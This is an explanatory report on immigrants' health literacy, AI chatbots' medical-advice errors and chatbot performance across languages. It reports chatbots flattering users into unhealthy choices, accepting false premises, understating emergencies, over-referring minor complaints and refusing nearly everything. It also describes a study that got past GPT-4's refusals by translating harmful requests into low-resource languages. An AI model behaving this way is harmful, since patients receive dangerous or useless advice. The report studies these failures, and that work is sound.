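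In the same analysis, the odds of finding it hard to tell whether health information on social media is true were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic respondents as for White respondents, and 1.96 times as high for Asian respondents. This fits the idea that some false posts go unrecognised. But two thirds of all respondents agreed that it was hard, and admitting the difficulty may be a sign of good judgment.

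### Literacy and taking medicines

If low literacy led people to believe false claims and then abandon treatment, people with low literacy should have worse adherence. In *Health literacy and medication adherence in adults from ethnic minority backgrounds*, Parmar, El Masri and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in type 2 diabetes. Only one of the seven studies they found reported a significant association after adjustment.

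| Participants | Number | Measure of adherence | Association with health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American adults recruited through social media | 53 | Questionnaire | Yes (r = 0.49) |
| Spanish-speaking Hispanic adults, Nashville | 149 | Questionnaire | Not significant |
| Adults of Mexican heritage, San Diego County | 279 | Prescription refills | Not significant |
| Mostly African American adults, Charleston | 125 | Questionnaire | Not significant |
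| Mostly African American adults, St. Louis | 208 | Questionnaire | Only before adjustment |
| Mostly African American adults, Georgia | 192 | Questionnaire | Not significant |
| Mixed group, 40% Hispanic, San Francisco | 408 | Pills missed in the past week | Not significant |

The positive result is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.49 would be substantial, but with only 53 people the true value could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 0.67. The participants also volunteered online and rated their own literacy and adherence, so confident people may have rated themselves highly on both.

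The two studies of Hispanic adults do not rule out an effect either. In Nashville, people with better health literacy had 1.6 times the odds of good adherence, but the margin of error (0.9 to 3.0) included both no difference and a threefold increase. In San Diego County, 91% of participants had limited health literacy, which left only 25 people to compare them with.

The studies may also have found so little because literacy affects accidental and deliberate non-adherence in opposite ways, which could cancel out when a study counts them together. Lee Lindquist and colleagues followed 254 older patients after they left hospital in Chicago. Patients with inadequate health literacy more often departed from their medication list by accident, while those with adequate literacy more often did so on purpose. This suggests that patients with adequate literacy are at least as prone to deliberate non-adherence,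 where false claims matter most.

In interviews, immigrants have given some of their reasons for delaying or stopping a medicine. *Health literacy and self-care among adult immigrants with type 2 diabetes* (Tørris and Nortvedt, 2024) reviewed 16 studies, most of them small. Among 23 Indian migrants in Sydney, some delayed starting tablets because they feared side effects or dependence, and some later gave them up for Ayurvedic medicine, a traditional Indian system. Turkish women in Vienna turned to herbal products because they also feared side effects and because doctors treated them dismissively.

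Not all of these fears come from misinformation. Metformin often upsets the stomach, so a patient who worries about side effects may be well informed. Cultural beliefs can also support adherence. Among 12 South Asian immigrants in the United States, religious belief did so, and those who used traditional remedies generally took them alongside their prescribed drugs.

The best evidence that literacy matters for an immigrant group's health is a trial that Tørris and Nortvedt describe. It enrolled 250 Korean immigrants with poorly controlled diabetes. A programme built around health literacy improved their knowledge, adherence and blood sugar. But the programme also included telephone coaching and daily blood sugar checks at home, so the literacy teaching may not explain all of the improvement.

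### Dosing errors

The evidence on children's medicines is stronger. Suen and colleagues describe a study of 2,110 parents at US paediatric clinics. Spanish speakers had 1.6 times the odds of making a dosing error compared with English speakers (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.9). The odds were about double among parents with limited health literacy and limited English.

A smaller New York study shows how this probably happens. It followed 165 parents, three quarters of them Hispanic, after their children left hospital. Parents with low health literacy were more likely to misunderstand the instructions and more likely not to follow them. After the researchers adjusted for misunderstanding, the remaining link between literacy and not following the instructions was small and no longer statistically significant. These parents mostly needed clearer instructions, and correcting false claims would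 not have helped them measure a dose.

Among 82 older Chinese Americans receiving home care in New York, those who knew less English had no more medication discrepancies than the others. But the group was small, and a home care nurse may catch mistakes that a patient managing medicines alone would miss.

### Other reasons for missing treatment

Cost is a serious alternative explanation for missed refills, because a pharmacy's records show the same gap whether a patient can't afford her tablets or is afraid of them. In the Nashville study of Spanish speakers, 81% had no health insurance. Tørris and Nortvedt reviewed interviews in which Latino immigrants named money and immigrant status among the obstacles to managing their diabetes.

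Many patients also lack an interpreter or anyone else to explain their treatment. In a Norwegian study of 120 Pakistani women with diabetes, 75% needed help understanding written medical information. Bhutanese women in the United States relied on relatives who spoke English. A son who interprets for his mother may leave out a question she is embarrassed to ask.

*Variations in Unmet Health Care Needs*, by Stimpson, Park and colleagues, analysed 3,964 social media users in the 2022 national survey. The odds of delaying or missing needed care were 2.24 times as high among people who had experienced racial or ethnic discrimination in medical care, 1.46 times as high among those with low trust in the health care system, and 1.40 times as high among those who saw a lot of misinformation on social media. The margins of error overlap, so discrimination may not have been the strongest factor. The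 last figure also complicates the Latino findings, because people in this survey who noticed a lot of misinformation were more likely to delay or miss care.

Fear of immigration enforcement could have the same effect. A man who avoids the clinic because he thinks it will share his address may run out of blood pressure tablets even if he believes everything his doctor told him. KFF's 2025 survey found that this worry is common among immigrants, but it does not show how many missed medicines because of it. Parmar and colleagues list income and insurance among the factors the diabetes studies adjusted for, but not immigration status.

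Finally, patients may have no information at all. In the Norwegian study, 30% of the women had received no information about their diabetes. A patient who does not know that diabetes tablets work only while she keeps taking them may stop when she feels well. A doctor can often tell missing information from false information by asking what she has heard about the tablets before explaining them. A patient who has heard nothing needs a different conversation from one whose cousin told her that the tablets ruin the kidneys.

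Missing or misunderstood instructions are the best-supported explanation for dosing errors. When patients deliberately stop taking a medicine, it is not yet clear how false claims compare with cost, discrimination or fear as a reason, because none of the studies described here measured all four in the same patients.

### Does "vulnerable community" blame patients?

Some people object to calling immigrants or people with low literacy "vulnerable to misinformation". The phrase suggests that patients are at fault, and it groups a Somali pharmacist with a Guatemalan farm worker as if they had the same problem. It can also excuse health services for their own errors. Suen and colleagues cite a study of Salford, in England, in which the odds of missing essential monitoring, such as blood tests for people on the anticoagulant warfarin, were about three times as high in the most deprived areas. Patients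 did not cause this missed monitoring, and teaching them to spot false posts would not prevent it.

The counterargument is that ignoring differences between groups also does harm. A health service that never records which parents make dosing errors will not discover that Spanish speakers make more of them, and has less reason to pay for Spanish labels. Tørris and Nortvedt favour "proportionate universalism", offering help to everyone and more help where the need is greater. They argue that targeting high-risk groups is vital but cannot by itself fix inequalities in power and resources.

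The objection to the wording is valid, but researchers still need to measure. They can do so without the disputed wording by naming the specific obstacle. A manager would know what to change after reading "This pharmacy prints its labels only in English," but not after reading "This community is vulnerable."

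## How often do AI chatbots give wrong medical advice, and why?

In a July 2026 test of three chatbots, doctors judged between 12% and 26% of answers about breathing problems unacceptable, and between 3% and 10% contained a major safety error. The error rate depends on the model, the subject and the wording of the question, so no single figure covers medical advice in general. People who use a chatbot also tend to make worse decisions than the chatbot would alone, because they leave out symptoms or misread the reply.

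### Tests of recent models

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots, through their public websites, on 150 questions that patients might ask. A third of the questions described emergencies. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

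| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Advised care that was not urgent enough | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| The same, emergencies only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

An ordinary user would probably get fewer serious errors than this, because few people who ask about a cough are having an emergency. The emergency figures also come from only 50 questions, so 8% is four answers.

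In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 98% on US medical licensing questions but 81% on a set of public-health claims. The three other models scored between 81% and 85% on those claims. The similar scores suggest that some claims are ambiguous or have disputable official answers, so the true error rate may be lower than 19%.

Exam questions are also much tidier than what patients type. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of the answers, and each conversation took the score of its worst answer. About one in five conversations were high-risk by this measure. The share was 8% to 12% for general health information but 40% to 48% for questions about a particular illness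 and its care.

One researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. The most common faults were incorrect or harmful advice (48%) and failure to refer the user to a professional (44%). But no doctor graded the answers, and nobody recorded whether users came to harm. The participants were paid online workers who were used to technology, so the results may differ for people with low health literacy.

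### False premises and sycophancy

A chatbot accepts a false premise when it answers a question without challenging a mistake in it. Someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin might write, "Since ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, how many can I take for my back?" A reply that gives only the usual dose is dangerous because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The model may have learned about that risk in training, but it produces text that fits the text before it, so it can answer a question about dose with a dose and leave out the warning.

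*When Helpfulness Backfires* describes a test using drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. The researchers asked models, including GPT-4o, to write advice telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol, which is the same drug. Models often complied even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

Sycophancy can cause errors even when the question contains no false claim. For example, if a man writes that he feels well and wants to stop taking his blood pressure tablets, a chatbot might praise him for listening to his body. In a quarter of the 128 high-risk conversations, ChatGPT approved of unhealthy behaviour or encouraged people to rely on it instead of professional help. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute these responses mainly to sycophancy.

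The opinions of family or friends can also influence a chatbot's advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In borderline cases, the recommendation changed 13% of the time when the prompt mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, and 3% of the time when it didn't. Only about half of the changes were to less urgent care, and nearly all of the advice stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable.

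### False claims in hospital notes and Reddit posts

The largest test of whether AI models accept false medical claims appeared in the January 2026 issue of The Lancet Digital Health. Mahmud Omar and colleagues sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives smaller totals, but a Lancet commentary, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, confirms the larger ones.

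The researchers took real hospital discharge notes and added one invented recommendation to each. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. For each item, they asked the model in neutral words whether the text contained anything medically wrong. They then repeated the question with ten kinds of faulty argument, such as an appeal to popularity.

| Material and framing | False claims accepted |
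|---|---|
| All material, neutral question | 32% |
| Hospital notes, neutral question | 46% |
| Reddit posts, neutral question | 9% |
| All material, "a senior doctor endorses this" | 35% |
| All material, warning of serious consequences if ignored | 34% |
| All material, "many people support this" | About 12% |

Hospital notes misled the models most often, at a rate 37 percentage points higher than Reddit posts. A senior doctor's endorsement raised the rate by only three points, according to Science-Based Medicine. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* also reports an increase, but Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* says the endorsement made models more sceptical. An appeal to popularity did make them more sceptical, perhaps because such phrases often accompany bad advice online.

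The wording of hospital notes may not explain the whole gap, because the claims may also have differed. Live Science says the researchers put the same claim into both styles, but Mount Sinai describes different claims in each. Many websites have debunked the common myths on Reddit. Few would have discussed an invented instruction to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet, so models had less to compare it with.

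The result still matters for patients who paste a discharge letter into a chatbot. The researchers asked the models to look for errors, but a patient would more likely ask for a simple summary, which gives the model less reason to check for errors. However, a claim copied from a family chat probably looks more like a Reddit post, and the models rejected most of those.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model, accepted up to 64%. Models with extra medical training generally did worse than general-purpose ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost every question.

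### Missing patient history

Advice can be correct for most people and wrong for the person asking. A plan to start lifting heavy weights is reasonable for a healthy 30-year-old but risky for someone who had hernia surgery two weeks ago. A doctor would usually ask about operations first, while a chatbot may write the plan without asking.

To estimate how often this happens, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella scored 5,657 of the conversations a second time, adding health details the user had revealed in earlier chats. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were unsafe for that user. The high-risk share rose most for fitness advice, from 28–38% to 55–68%.

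ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier chats when it answered, so these figures describe what it could have taken into account. Access alone would not be enough, because in the high-risk cases the researchers examined, ChatGPT often adapted its tone and content to the user's circumstances without adding a warning.

### Clinics and government pages as sources

Searching the web gives a chatbot newer information, but also brings in pages from companies with something to sell. A mother who asks whether stem cells help with autism may get an answer that links to a clinic offering the treatment, even though there is no good evidence that it works.

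Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes how researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. They ran 540 queries from five cities and collected 5,025 links. For-profit providers accounted for 23.4% of the links, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%. The for-profit share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

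About 17% of the commercial links led to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism, which the researchers had not asked about. The researchers suspect that these clinics published pages on stem cells mainly to attract visitors from search engines.

The share of commercial links is a poor measure of accuracy, because a chatbot can link to a clinic while warning against its treatment, or give bad advice without linking to any company. Grok had the fewest commercial links here, but Grok 4.1 made the most major safety errors in the July test of breathing questions.

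One way to keep clinics out of a chatbot's sources is to restrict it to official ones. The White House did this with America.gov, a government chatbot launched on 29 September 2026. Its developers used Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News and got both correct and incorrect answers. One doctor's 37 questions cannot establish a general error rate.

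Official sources can also be wrong. America.gov's health answers cite agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the CDC, whose page on vaccines and autism contradicts the evidence. A chatbot that summarises that page accurately will mislead parents. A chatbot's operator can also change its answers at any time. Legum reports that America.gov's chatbot was censored within hours of its launch, so test results from one day may not hold the next.

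### Cautions that fade

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to stop her antidepressant, and it tells her to speak to her doctor first. Forty messages later, after she has described how hard it is to get an appointment, it gives her a schedule for cutting the dose and no warning. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and in a long chat most of that text may favour the answer the user wants.

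OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It was writing about people in mental distress, and it gave no figure for how quickly the safeguards weaken. Most tests cannot measure this decline because, like the July test of breathing questions, they consist of one question and one answer.

Some cautions have also become rarer in newer models. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports on 855 answers from each of 27 models to mental health questions. A statement that the model was not a doctor appeared in 13% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and in none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. For Google's Flash models, the share fell from 19.3% in version 2.5 to 0.4% in version 3.7.

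Newer models still usually advise people to consult a professional. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90.6% of answers, Grok 4.6 in 92.3% and Claude Fable 5 in 79.4%. This advice is probably more useful than reminding users that they are talking to software. But as Xiao and colleagues point out, a disclaimer does not make an answer safe if its main recommendation is wrong.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

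The best-known test of ChatGPT Health found that it understated the urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex to obtain 960 responses. In the emergency cases, ChatGPT Health often recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed to go to hospital at once.

The 52% error rate comes from 64 responses to four cases, which covered only two conditions: worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health recognised the warning signs but discounted them, for example because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions.

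When a patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses. After the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, it displayed the helpline in none of the 16.

The format of the test may explain part of the 52%. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the original format, 17% of responses to emergencies were not urgent enough. When the models answered patient-style messages in their own words, 50% were not urgent enough, but all of these still recommended care the same day.

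The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and their results do not show that the asthma advice is safe. A patient who has used a rescue inhaler four times without relief may not be able to wait for an afternoon appointment.

A confident tone does not help users spot such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the models rated their own confidence, and they rated it high in all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated.

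Chatbots can also be too cautious. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65% of responses to minor complaints, usually a doctor's visit when the patient could have stayed at home. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with patients, a chatbot was very cautious about medicines but readily encouraged diagnostic tests. When the other models in the comparison, including GPT-5.5, mentioned tests, they recommended them without any caution 92% to 99% of the time. Unnecessary scans are rarely fatal, but they can be a heavy expense for people without insurance.

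### Why people do worse than the model alone

A trial in Nature Medicine in February 2026 compared what models can do with what people achieve when using them. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom short medical scenarios and asked them to name a possible condition and choose the next step, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, typically a search engine.

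When researchers gave full medical scenarios directly to AI models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right next step 56% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition only about a third of the time, and 43% chose the right next step (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). They did no better than people without a chatbot.

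Part of the gap arose because people left out details. Riddle describes two participants who were given the same life-threatening scenario. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot advised going to the emergency room. The other described the headache less dramatically, and the chatbot suggested aspirin and staying at home. A doctor would have asked how quickly the pain came on, but the chatbot based its advice only on what the participants wrote.

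People also missed useful information in the chatbots' replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. Replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants had no reliable way to choose between them. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice on when to seek care, notes that ambiguous advice can lead patients to seek care they don't need or delay care they do need.

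People with low health literacy would probably do worse at both stages, since they may not know which symptoms matter or what an unfamiliar diagnosis means. This is an inference from how the errors arose. The participants also described invented symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse.

A more accurate model would give better advice on what to do next, which the models themselves often got wrong in the trial. It would help less with symptoms that users leave out, unless it also asked better questions. OpenAI told Riddle that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns.

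### How far older results still apply

Companies replace their models faster than journals publish tests of them.

| Test | Models or chatbots | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* | GPT-6 Luna Decisions, Clef, Clef-flash, Jev 1.14 | Published October 2026 |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | Newer versions of all three |
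| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | ChatGPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | All replaced |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 to 5.4, Claude 4.6 models, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | All replaced |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 | OpenAI's models have since changed |
| The Lancet Digital Health study | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and others | GPT-4o and Llama 3 replaced |
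| The Nature Medicine trial | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | All replaced |
| Simon Fraser University | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Grok | Companies update these often |
| Gounder | America.gov, built with Gemini and Grok | Launched September 2026 |

An audit in BMJ Open found that half of the medical answers from Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok were problematic. This result is still in circulation, but it is an older one. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* dates the testing to February 2025. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

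OpenAI has reported large improvements since then. In June 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model for free users, matched its more powerful models on health questions (Çıtak, 2026). OpenAI measured a 71% drop in incorrect health statements over two months, according to gentic.news. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the rate of made-up statements in general, not just about health, fell from 12.2% to 4.2% (The Next Web, 2026).

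Real conversations do not show the same steady improvement. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Newer models may refuse fewer questions, which gives them more chances to give bad advice. They may also hold longer conversations, which are more likely to contain at least one poor answer. The data end in February 2026, so OpenAI's later gains could be real.

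### Do chatbots now correct more errors than they introduce?

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that a chatbot's advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. That comparison is the relevant one for someone whose other source is a family WhatsApp group. The models in The Lancet Digital Health study accepted only 9% of the Reddit myths, and most of those models were weaker than the ones people use today.

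Whether a chatbot does more good than harm also depends on how many people were wrong before they asked. Suppose that 35 of 100 parents believe that the MMR vaccine causes autism, the share found among Somali parents in Minneapolis in 2014. If all 100 ask a chatbot that is right 81% of the time, and all believe the answer, it will correct about 28 parents and mislead about 12. When everyone believes the answer, a chatbot corrects more people than it misleads if the share who start out wrong is larger than its error rate. Vaccines were among the chatbots' best subjects in the BMJ Open audit, so a chatbot could correct more of these parents and mislead fewer, provided its answers are as good in Somali.

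The calculation is less favourable when most people already know the truth. If only 5 in 100 hold a false belief, the same chatbot will correct 4 people and mislead 18. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot is equally accurate with everyone, but a sycophantic one will make more mistakes with people who already believe something false. It assumes too that people take in correct answers, and the Nature Medicine trial shows that many do not.

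Some errors are also more serious than others, and missing one emergency can do more harm than correcting many myths can prevent. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, advises against using chatbots to judge emergencies but recommends them before or after a doctor's appointment. His advice is little help to people who use a chatbot because they cannot get an appointment.

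The case for chatbots is strongest for well-known myths, because many users believe them and chatbots usually answer correctly. It is much weaker for questions about a person's own symptoms or medicines. To find out whether chatbots help users, researchers would need to record what people believed before they asked, what the chatbot told them and what they did next.

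## Do chatbots serve people worse in other languages or in simple, misspelt English?

The best commercial chatbots score only a few points lower on medical exam questions in other languages than in English, but many other models do far worse in languages such as Swahili and Zulu. Simple wording has a smaller effect. In the most direct test, the answers were still correct but left out slightly more. The large language comparisons don't include Somali or Haitian Creole, so the quality of chatbots' medical advice in those languages is largely unknown.

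### Why language affects the answer

Most of the text that language models learn from is in English. English sources made up more than 92% of the training text for GPT-3, a 2020 model, according to *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Some of what a model learns in English carries over to other languages, so it may correctly answer a Zulu question about a drug that no Zulu website describes. But its training text contains few Zulu words for organs, tests and side effects, so it may use the wrong one.

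Drug names and doses are easy to mistranslate. In 2021 Breena Taira and colleagues asked native speakers to check how Google Translate handled common emergency department instructions. The Spanish versions kept the meaning 94% of the time, and the Armenian ones 55%. One Chinese version turned Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, into soybean. An Armenian version recommended an anti-tank missile for pain instead of ibuprofen. Today's chatbots probably translate better, but their mistakes may also be harder to spot than these. A patient might not notice a lost decimal comma that turned 2,5 ml of a child's medicine into 25 ml.

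Developers also do much of their safety training in English, using examples of requests to refuse and emergencies to recognise. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training text available, including Zulu. GPT-4 complied with about 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% in at least one of the other languages. The requests were not patients' questions, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4.

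Labelling training examples by English keywords can make a model unsafe in other languages, even those with plenty of available text. For *HerHealthEval*, Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on women's health questions in English, French and Arabic. Software searched each example for English keywords to label it "routine" or "see a doctor". The translated examples lacked those words, so the software labelled most of them routine. The trained model then rated as routine 99.4% of the French and Arabic cases that needed a doctor.

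When the researchers copied the labels from the English originals instead, the share fell to 57% in French and 56% in Arabic. That is still very high, but even in English the model had missed 72% of such cases before any extra training. The percentages are rough because the correct answers came from a keyword rule rather than doctors. The fall after the correction is better evidence, because the researchers changed only the labels.

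### Comparisons across languages

*HealMed* (2026), the most careful recent comparison, contains 1,000 medical questions in nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. The researchers tested 14 models on the multiple-choice questions and on questions about whether one medical statement follows from another.

Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged between 79% and 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, at most 5.5 points below their average in the six languages with more training text. None of the nine open or medically specialised models averaged more than 60% in the same three languages. The strongest of these, Qwen3-32B, scored 21.7 points lower in those three languages than in the other six.

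These averages combine three languages with very different results. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across all 14 models and how often ten of them wrote a poor answer (one scored below 3 out of 5) to an open question.

| Language | Accuracy compared with English | Poor written answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 points lower | 17.4% |
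| Thai | 5.9 points lower | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points lower | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points lower | 59.7% |

Half of the written answers in Swahili and 64% of those in Zulu had problems with medical terms. Of the Zulu answers, 31% used the wrong language or mixed languages. The chatbots rarely refused to answer. GPT-4o declined 2% of the open questions in Zulu, and GPT-5.4 declined none.

A Zulu speaker who uses ChatGPT would probably get much better answers than the table suggests, because eight of the ten models that wrote answers were open or medically specialised. GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 out of 5 in the better-resourced languages and 4.35 in the other three. But another AI model gave these scores, and it may rate Zulu answers less accurately than English ones.

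The results matter more for a clinic or charity that builds its own chatbot on an open model, perhaps to keep patient data on its own computers. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a model. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both scored about 65% overall, but Qwen lost 26.8 points in the lower-resource languages and Gemma lost 9.7. A model with extra medical training would not solve the problem either, since the three medical models lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points.

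Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in an even larger comparison, which tested 56 models in 12 languages and collected more than 32 million responses. Nearly all the models did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The two studies are not fully independent, because *HealMed* took its first-draft translations in seven languages from Yang and colleagues' project.

Some of the measured gap may come from translating the questions. Yang and colleagues found notably smaller differences among well-resourced languages with questions originally written in Spanish than with questions originally written in English. In HealMed, the experts' corrections to the Zulu translations raised some scores and lowered others, by 5.8 points on average. Translation problems of that size could not explain most of a 28.9-point loss.

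Developers can narrow the gap by training on more languages. Yang and colleagues trained small models on medical material in 12 languages and raised their performance by nearly 40% on average and more than threefold in some cases where training data was scarce. *CURE-Med* (2026) reports improvements in all 13 languages it covers, with especially large gains in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba.

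### What exam questions leave out

These tests cover only some of the languages that immigrants speak.

| Language | HealMed | Yang and colleagues | CURE-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese | Yes | Yes | No |
| Korean | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnamese | No | No | Yes |
| Amharic | No | No | Yes |
| Arabic | No | No | No |
| Somali | No | No | No |
| Haitian Creole | No | No | No |

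A chatbot's result in Swahili is weak evidence of how well it would do in Somali. Both languages are spoken in East Africa, but they belong to unrelated families and have different amounts of text online. Even results in Swahili and Zulu, both low-resource languages, differed by more than 13 points in the same test.

Exam questions are also complete, correctly spelt and in one language. A patient might instead write "me duele el pecho when I climb the stairs" and not mention that the pain started yesterday. *MATRI* (2026), a paper on a maternal health chatbot in India, found that real questions were short, lacked detail and mixed languages. The chatbot therefore looks for high-risk messages first and answers them with text written by experts, not by the language model.

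A model that lacks a detail should ask for it, but multiple-choice tests do not measure whether it does. When Albattra and colleagues removed details from some questions, their small model recognised 86% of the gaps before extra training but almost none afterwards.

People who read little may prefer to send a voice message. Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text, and if it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the model receives the wrong dose. Tests that use typed questions cannot detect such mistakes.

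Local expressions cause further problems. A Mexican patient who says "tengo azúcar" ("I have sugar") usually means they have diabetes. In the opinion article *The generative illusion* (2025), Joseph, Jose and Jose argue, without offering measurements, that models can interpret common words such as "bukhar" (fever) but often miss the local ideas behind them.

Exam questions also don't usually contain the false claims that circulate in a particular community. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 papers on software that detects health misinformation. Of those papers, 72% studied only English and two covered more than one language. None of the language comparisons here can establish whether a chatbot would correct the autism claim in Somali.

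### Misspellings and simple wording

Most misspellings do little harm, because models are trained on forum posts where people write "diabetis" and "water pill" alongside the correct medical terms. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) gives this as the reason models can often interpret informal descriptions of symptoms, though irrelevant details can still cause errors.

Spelling mistakes are most dangerous when they produce another real word. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic model, reports that native speakers tested an earlier version with misspelt and mixed-dialect questions. The model worked out the intended meaning almost every time, except when a mistake had turned one word into another. In Arabic a single dot separates "hamil" (pregnant) from "khamil" (inactive), so a misplaced dot might hide the fact that a woman asking about a drug is pregnant. English has similar pairs,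 such as "hypertension" and "hypotension". The developers wrote 20,000 examples to teach the model to ask what the user meant, but did not use them in its final training.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, tested whether simple wording affects chatbots' answers. They took 60 low-risk questions, for example about the HPV vaccine, and wrote each in English and Chinese, in formal and informal language, and in wording typical of people with high or low health literacy. They also varied the openings and framings, and sent the resulting 4,320 prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

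The models answered all the questions, and two medically trained researchers who checked 230 answers found no factual errors. But answers to prompts with low-literacy wording were less complete, scoring 0.117 points worse on a five-point scale of missing information, and contained fewer concrete next steps. Informal language made no measurable difference to the amount of missing information.

One of the 60 questions was about rabies treatment after an animal bite. Someone might type "dog bit me do i need all the shots", and a chatbot might reply that the vaccine is necessary. That answer could be correct but leave out that a doctor may stop the course if the dog stays healthy for ten days.

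The difference in completeness between the model with the fullest answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the one with the least complete, Llama 3.3, was almost seven times as large as the effect of wording. Four of the five models gave slightly fuller answers to Chinese prompts than to English ones. That result does not extend to low-resource languages, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether patients understood less or made worse decisions.

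They also told the models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the language. The instruction reduced the missing-information score by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but slightly increased it for DeepSeek. A developer would therefore have to test such an instruction on each model.

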